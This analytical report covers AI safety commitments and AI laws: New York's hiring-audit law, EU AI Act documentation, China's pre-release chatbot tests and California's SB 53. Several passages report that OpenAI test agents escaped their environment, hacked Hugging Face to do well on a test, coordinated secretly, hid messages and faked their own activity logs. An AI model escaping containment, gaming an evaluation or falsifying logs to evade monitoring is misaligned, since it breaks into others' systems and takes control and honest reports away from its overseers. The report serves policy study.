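OpenAI faced a more direct test in the summer of 2026. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Then on 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

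These steps were expensive, and OpenAI took them while competing closely with Anthropic and Google, which is evidence against the view that a company will never slow down unless its rivals do. But it is unclear how much the framework contributed. OpenAI's software had just broken into another company, and concern about lawsuits and customers might have led it to pause even without the framework. OpenAI also decided for itself how long the pause would last. As its models approached the highest thresholds, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

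### Why rivals find it hard to slow down together

In the earlier example of two firms, each would gain from testing if the other tested too. They could agree to test, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported the idea the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money.

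A company can generally slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, so the case depends heavily on whether several leaders made an agreement by publicly endorsing the same proposal. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for a waiver to begin work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

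The plaintiffs argue that private companies should not settle the matter among themselves, but they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. A law binding every company would avoid this problem. Conditional promises like Anthropic's also avoid it, since a company can announce how it will respond to its rivals without making a deal with them. But the company then has to know what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

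Governments can also bring companies together, as France did with the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. Developers promised shutdown mechanisms that cover training and internal use. They also promised to share warnings of serious incidents with governments and researchers, and to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, each company will more easily see whether its rivals are taking care.

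The Call is weaker at getting companies to hold back together. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so signatories cannot tell when they or their rivals are supposed to stop. Developers need to support outside testing only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy by carrying on as before. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so a signatory that delayed a model could still lose customers to Google. The Seoul commitments at least set a deadline, so outsiders could check which companies had published a framework by then.

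### Do promises fail, or do they create new practices?

Competition may explain why companies break their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited rivals when they loosened their commitments, and Firstpost quotes Anthropic as blaming "heightened competition" along with a lack of effective regulation. Companies mainly dropped or added conditions to the promises that could have forced them to fall behind, while they kept their promises to publish more reports and made more of them.

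Voluntary commitments may also create practices that would not otherwise exist. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because the third safety level in its policy required them. It also says other companies adopted similar frameworks and, in some cases, similar filters. Legislators in California, New York and the EU then wrote rules requiring such frameworks, so a promise can remain in force after a company no longer wants to keep it. But most of this is Anthropic's own account of its influence. Other developers had models with the same dangerous knowledge and might have built filters anyway.

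The two readings are compatible. A company might build a filter it can afford because it promised to, but break the promise when keeping it would mean months of delay. This explanation fits the evidence best so far, although the evidence covers only a few companies and comes mostly from what they chose to publish. Older industries, such as chemicals, have longer records of self-regulation.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need dated internal records from before and after each promise, covering planned tests, completed tests and release decisions. They would also need to know when a rival was about to release a similar model. The table shows invented results for 80 releases.

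| Releases with every planned test completed | Before the promise | After the promise |
|---|---|---|
| No similar rival release expected | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Similar rival release expected | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Here the promise raises the completion rate by 40 percentage points when there is little pressure but by only 5 points when a rival is close, so both readings would be partly right. If the bottom row rose from 8 to 16, the promise would still be working under competition. If neither row changed, it would have had no visible effect. Even 80 releases would be too few to be sure, because the 35-point gap between the two gains is only about 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance. Companies in a hurry could also plan fewer tests, so researchers would have to check the plans as well as the completion rate.

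Records from developers that made no promise would help rule out other causes, such as customers demanding more testing. A company's engineering plans would show whether it had already decided to build a particular safeguard before making the promise. Outsiders rarely see such documents. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review will not assess results. Reviewers with access to old release plans could estimate what the policy changed.

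## Do firms comply with AI laws? Hiring audits, model documentation and Chinese pre-release tests

Outsiders usually have to judge a company's voluntary commitments by what it chooses to publish. A law can require a company to produce evidence, but someone still has to check it, and three AI laws assign that job to different people. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software and relies mainly on complaints to find those that don't. The EU requires developers to document general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission can fine them for failing to do so. China requires companies to test a chatbot and file it with the state before releasing it to the public.

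### New York's law on hiring software

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applications. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias by sex and race every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers that skip these steps.

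The software doesn't have to pass the audit. The auditor reports each group's selection rate as a percentage of the highest group's rate, the ratio used in the 80 percent guideline described earlier. An employer can publish a ratio of 50 percent and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The city was relying on publicity to give employers a reason to choose fairer software, since applicants could avoid an employer whose software looked biased.

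Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so these figures do not show that 95 percent of them broke it. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other considerations, including a person's judgement. An employer that gives a software score 51 percent of the weight and an interview 49 percent therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but weights the two equally does not. An applicant would see no difference between the two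 employers, and the software could be just as biased at the second.

An employer with no published audit might therefore use no such software, or might have concluded that the law does not cover how it uses it. It might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report where nobody can find it, or have decided to keep the results private after seeing them. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful, but an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, including the 18 that published audits, 90 percent of them complied with the duty to publish, but if it covered 200, only 9 percent did.

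Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

Even an employer that knows the law covers it may have a reason not to publish an audit. The city can fine it up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is about $27,000 a year. Publishing a poor result gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost the employer much more, so compliance can be most expensive for employers with the most biased software. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish audits from such claims.

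### What the published audits contained

The published audits looked reassuring. Of the 386 ratios in the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent were above the 80 percent guideline. But employers with poor results could have withheld them or stopped using the software, so the published reports do not represent all hiring tools.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, assembled a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching because the city keeps no central collection and employers put the reports in different parts of their websites. Some employers and auditors posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a proper copy.

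Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which could change the result. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's rate is 84 percent of the men's, which is above the guideline. Now suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the software advanced 10 of them. The ratio would fall to 74 percent if all 40 were women, since the women's rate would then be 52 out of 140, and rise to 98 percent if all were men. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many tools could fall below the guideline.

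The required measure can also miss how an employer uses the software. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the ratio is 100 percent, meaning parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate. An audit that follows the city's formula can fail to detect this difference.

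Auditors had trouble getting better data because Local Law 144 places its duties on the employer, while an outside vendor usually built the software and holds much of the information an auditor needs. In most of the interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors also called the 80 percent guideline a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients, even though the law does not mention it.

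The law led some employers to publish audits that would probably not otherwise exist, and it created business for auditors. Nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer. To show that, researchers would need comparable results from before and after the law, including from employers that published nothing.

### What the city's own checks missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

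The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can commit several. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison gives no breach rate for employers in general, but it does show that the city missed possible problems in documents it already had.

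The city had little reason to expect complaints to fill the gap, because an applicant who receives no notice may never learn that software scored the application. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, it also failed to pass 75 percent of them to the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

In June 2025, the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and took an "education-first approach". Given the test calls, the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers broke the law.

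The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely, including through demonstrations of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate all the violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

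The city changed its approach to enforcement in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decisions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

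It is not yet clear whether more aggressive enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has affected employers that use hiring software. The early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concerned delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, and none involved Local Law 144. In one, the department won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency, so it can pursue large cases about hiring when it has the evidence and decides to act.

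With its larger staff, the department could also measure how many employers break the law. It could choose 100 employers at random from those with no published audit and require each to explain what software it uses and how. If 30 of them needed an audit, the estimated breach rate would be 30 percent, give or take about nine percentage points. Or the council could require every employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such software and, if so, why the law does or does not apply. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, whatever software it used.

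### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers who release a general-purpose AI model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Many developers distribute their models through Hugging Face, where each project can have a "card", a page describing its contents and how to use it.

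Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million cards for references to the Act. The search covered projects created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Two researchers separately read all 2,000 matches and kept the 1,394 cards that did refer to the law, or about one in 3,000 of those searched.

| What the card did | Number of cards |
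|---|---|
| Claimed compliance or said who was responsible for it | 1,129 |
| Offered information about the Act | 137 |
| Offered a tool or data to help others comply | 116 |
| Said that the Act did not apply | 9 |
| Alleged a violation | 3 |

Most of the 1,129 statements were a sentence or a short paragraph. Some developers said that their model complied, and others said that users in Europe were responsible for following the law. Few statements explained what anyone had done to comply. Developers could write statements like these as paper compliance with almost no effort, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not check whether the statements were true.

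The small number of mentions is weak evidence of non-compliance. The documentation duties cover only some of the 4.2 million projects, because the total included datasets and demonstration apps, and many of the models are small or specialised. A developer can also publish a training-data summary without naming the law that requires it, put the documents on its own website or, where the Act allows, give them only to regulators and business customers. The search left out private projects, projects that require users to accept terms before access, and cards in languages other than English.

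Free open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk (a category for the most capable models). Their developers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and its developer must publish details such as its architecture. An earlier study, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that only 37.8 percent of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. This suggests that some developers relying on the exemption could not easily show that they qualify.

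As in New York, developers usually decide first whether the law covers them, and they can get it wrong. One developer claimed that the Act's general-purpose duties applied only to models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act's definition contains no such threshold. A model outside the definition can still fall under other parts of the Act, depending on how people use it.

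Users could in principle find the mistakes. The researchers found 41 discussions on the platform that mentioned the Act, and 15 of them reported possible violations. One user started ten of the 15, and other people reported that user as a spammer in three of those ten. The other five complaints amount to very little outside checking for a platform with millions of projects.

The discussions also contained better evidence that the Act had an effect. The developer of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, said it had withdrawn versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. It was also consolidating its products, so it might have retired the old versions anyway. A count of cards that mention the Act would miss withdrawals like this, since a developer has no reason to add a compliance statement to the card of a model it is withdrawing.

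To measure compliance properly, researchers would have to start with models that the documentation duties clearly cover and check for each required document. Two studies cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did check the contents of cards. In one, only 3.47 percent of 11,682 popular dataset cards described where the data came from. The other scored 100 model cards, which usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information. Both studies used the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed and which do not apply to most projects on the platform. They show how much documentation developers would have to add if those duties covered them, but not how many developers are breaking the law now.

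### China's tests before release

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but not to systems used only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this covers public chatbots. The regulator reported that 302 generative-AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024.

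A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), set numerical pass marks for complying with the rules. It lists 31 risks, ranging from undermining national unity to discrimination, theft of trade secrets and inaccurate answers. The company, or an outside assessor it hires, checks samples of the training data and of the model's answers against the pass marks.

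| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, read by people | 1,000 answers | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last two rows should be read together, because a chatbot that refused every question would meet the 95 percent mark but fail the other test. To pass both with the minimum samples, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions include some about China's political system and history, so a company cannot just block every question that mentions politics.

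A company could still improve its odds by sampling repeatedly. If 89 percent of a model's answers are acceptable, just below the 90 percent mark, it has about a one-in-six chance of passing on a random sample of 1,000 questions. If the company drew five separate samples and submitted only the best, its chance would rise to about 60 percent. This would help less if officials asked their own questions, as *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (*Financial Times*, 2024) reported they did. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company consulted others in the industry, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

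That account comes from only one company, but it describes a developer changing its model before release after an official check found a problem. The evidence on New York and Hugging Face does not include that step.

Studies of Chinese models' answers are consistent with compliance. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for OpenAI's and Meta's models. When Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. The gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in ability probably does not explain them.

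The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The centre works for a government that wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's university research.

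These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the 2023 rules. China already censored the internet, so Chinese training data may contain fewer critical texts, and companies already faced penalties for publishing forbidden content. In September 2022, almost a year before the rules took effect, MIT Technology Review reported in *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* that Baidu's image generator would not draw Tiananmen Square. Some of the refusals that Pan and Xu measured would probably have happened without the rules. A better estimate would compare versions of the same model from before and after its company prepared for the tests.

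Whether the rules work is also separate from whether they do any good. If a chatbot refuses to answer a student's question about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, the rule has worked as the government intended, but it has kept information from the student. The same procedure could make a model refuse to help someone build a weapon, which most people would welcome. A high refusal rate is evidence that a developer responded to a rule, and anyone who thinks the rule is harmful has reason to count that compliance against it.

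### What the three laws can and cannot show together

The main differences between the laws are in who decides that a rule applies and what happens before anyone checks.

| | New York | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first judges whether the law applies | The employer | The developer | The company, but any public chatbot is easy for the regulator to see |
| When officials usually check | After a complaint | After release | Before release |
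| What a company can do before that check | Use the software | Offer the model | Develop the service, but not open it to the public |

In New York, an employer can avoid the audit by giving the software slightly less weight, and the city would have to examine its hiring process to dispute this. A Chinese company that opens a chatbot to the public would find it hard to argue that the rules don't cover it. But making clear whom a law covers would not be enough on its own. All 32 companies New York reviewed had published audits, which suggests they accepted that the law covered them, and the city still missed most of the potential violations.

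Requiring approval before release also changes the deterrence calculation. In the earlier example, a developer that skipped its tests had a 5 percent chance of getting caught. If it needs approval, it has to submit the model to the regulator and earns nothing from the public until the model passes. The regulator no longer has to find most of the offenders, but it still has to recognise a bad model.

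Some harms are easier to recognise than others. A Chinese official can type a forbidden question and read the reply. A New York official would need data on real applicants to learn whether hiring software treats them fairly, and even auditors hired by employers have struggled to get that data. Testing before release might therefore be much less effective at preventing bias in hiring than at enforcing political censorship.

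The Chinese government also has powers over companies that New York's consumer department lacks, so the contrast cannot show how much of the difference comes from the tests. It also does not show that Chinese companies comply more fully, because researchers counted documents in New York and on Hugging Face, but in China they measured models' answers, mostly to political questions. A study of chatbots' answers would be unlikely to reveal, for instance, whether Chinese companies were ignoring the 96 percent threshold for training data.

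## What laws on frontier AI have changed inside the leading companies

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU's AI Act places similar duties on many of the same companies. SB 53 leaves most decisions about checks and standards to the companies, whereas New York City's law on hiring software prescribes an annual audit and China's rules for chatbots set pass marks.

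Both laws have changed what developers publish, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how developers test and contain their models. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a California official said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The table summarises what these large developers must produce, based on the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

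| Document | What the developer must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk; review the framework every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Report on each new model | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, no later than the release | The public |
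| Assessments of internal use | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services or, in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |

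The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

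SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it before passing the bill. Winshell (2025) criticised these limits in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report breaches of SB 53. However, SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

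A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the rules on documents, incident reports or misleading statements, or if it fails to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

### How a company's own document becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework breaks the law, even if no harm follows. The state has to prove only that the company did not follow the framework, not that its tests were poor.

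SB 53 gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely. Suppose Developer A writes that it will test every new model's hacking ability for ten working days before release, while Developer B writes that it tests hacking ability "as appropriate". Both then release a model after three days of tests. The Attorney General could sue Developer A, but would struggle to show that Developer B had broken its framework.

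Developer A could also shorten the ten days in its framework to three. It would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's approval. SB 53 also does not clearly prevent it from releasing the model before publishing the change. Companies can therefore still abandon their practices if they explain why, though Anthropic was right that they can no longer do so quietly.

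The state also has few ways to find out whether a company follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

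### Separate documents for the law

AI developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one by around the time the law took effect, and California's legislators acknowledged in the law that the major developers were already doing so.

The frameworks have since become more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five were already on METR's list. The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. The timing suggests that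 the deadlines had an effect, but the companies were also building more capable models and might have expanded their frameworks for that reason.

A clearer effect of the laws is that two leading developers now have one document for legal compliance and another for their voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, the first such plan from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law's requirements or differ from them. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. It uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, while its older Preparedness Framework still sets out its own approach to the most serious risks.

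Because SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies to the legal document, the state would find it much harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary one. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, was in its voluntary policy. But the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company that lied about following its voluntary policy could still face a penalty.

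European rules also probably led OpenAI to address a risk it had dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its later legal framework includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories of risk, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, but METR (2025) used the same four categories in a sample framework based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI set no risk levels for manipulation, however, and said that monitoring after release might address the problem better than tests beforehand. The framework does not show that the rules led to any new test.

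Much of the document's wording gives OpenAI discretion. The company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", "may" ask outside experts for advice, and warns that most of its tiers for loss of control could change substantially. It may have chosen this wording because it was worried about penalties or because it did not yet know how to measure these risks.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

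The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its February 2026 complaint concerned the coding tool GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

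OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the same documents ambiguous.

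The dispute illustrates the problem with enforcing rules that a company wrote for itself. OpenAI wrote the requirement, interpreted it when releasing the model and judged whether the model met the condition. A court could reject that interpretation, but someone would have to bring a case first. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The September complaint covered the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's new legal framework describes tiers of risk, but the safety reports for these releases did not assign the models a tier. OpenAI had instead assessed them under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said did not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had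 complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the legal framework as an explanation of how its practices matched particular regulations.

The complaint seems weaker on the missing tiers than on loss of control. OpenAI said in the legal framework that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it did not clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. However, it said it estimates the risk of loss of control, and SB 53 requires a public summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment a developer does under its framework. If OpenAI assessed that risk, it should have summarised the results somewhere in its reports. If it did not assess the risk, it may have broken its own framework.

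Even if the Midas Project is right, the penalty would be small. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four risk categories counted separately for each release. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $12 million about every five hours. A ruling could matter more than the penalty, because other developers would learn how strictly a court reads a framework.

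### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them do well on a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

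At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The table compares the break-in with the four kinds of incident that developers must report.

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
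| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents hid messages and faked logs, but people can disagree about whether this showed materially greater catastrophic risk |

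The last row leaves some room to doubt Snow's conclusion. The agents were taking a test, but SB 53 excludes deception during a test only if the test was designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had been reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

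Legislators had deliberately made the reporting rule this narrow. The committee's analysis lists a late change that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. As a result, a developer must tell the state if its agents escape and injure someone, but may not have to if nobody is injured, even though regulators could learn just as much about weak containment from either case.

This is a serious gap in a law whose main purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The public learned about the break-in from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. The company limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed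 irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim. Auditors would have had a right to look for the flaw in the test environment, though they might have missed it.

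### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

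OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In 2025, it had warned him that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but new companies often could not. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, made a similar objection to OpenAI's new proposal. He said the extra monitoring could protect established companies from competition, but that the public might need it. The harm to small companies would depend on whether the new duties kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

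By August, OpenAI had responded to the break-in by pausing some training and adding monitoring. SB 53 did not require that monitoring, which is why OpenAI proposed to amend it. The break-in therefore explains the change better than the law does, although concern about future regulation may have contributed. An amendment could still stop OpenAI from dropping the monitoring when it becomes inconvenient, and require its rivals to add it too.

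In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents and would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency.

California did not wait for a new law before taking OpenAI to court. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that:

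- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during tests, while assuring the public that it kept strict control.
- In the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.
- It admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

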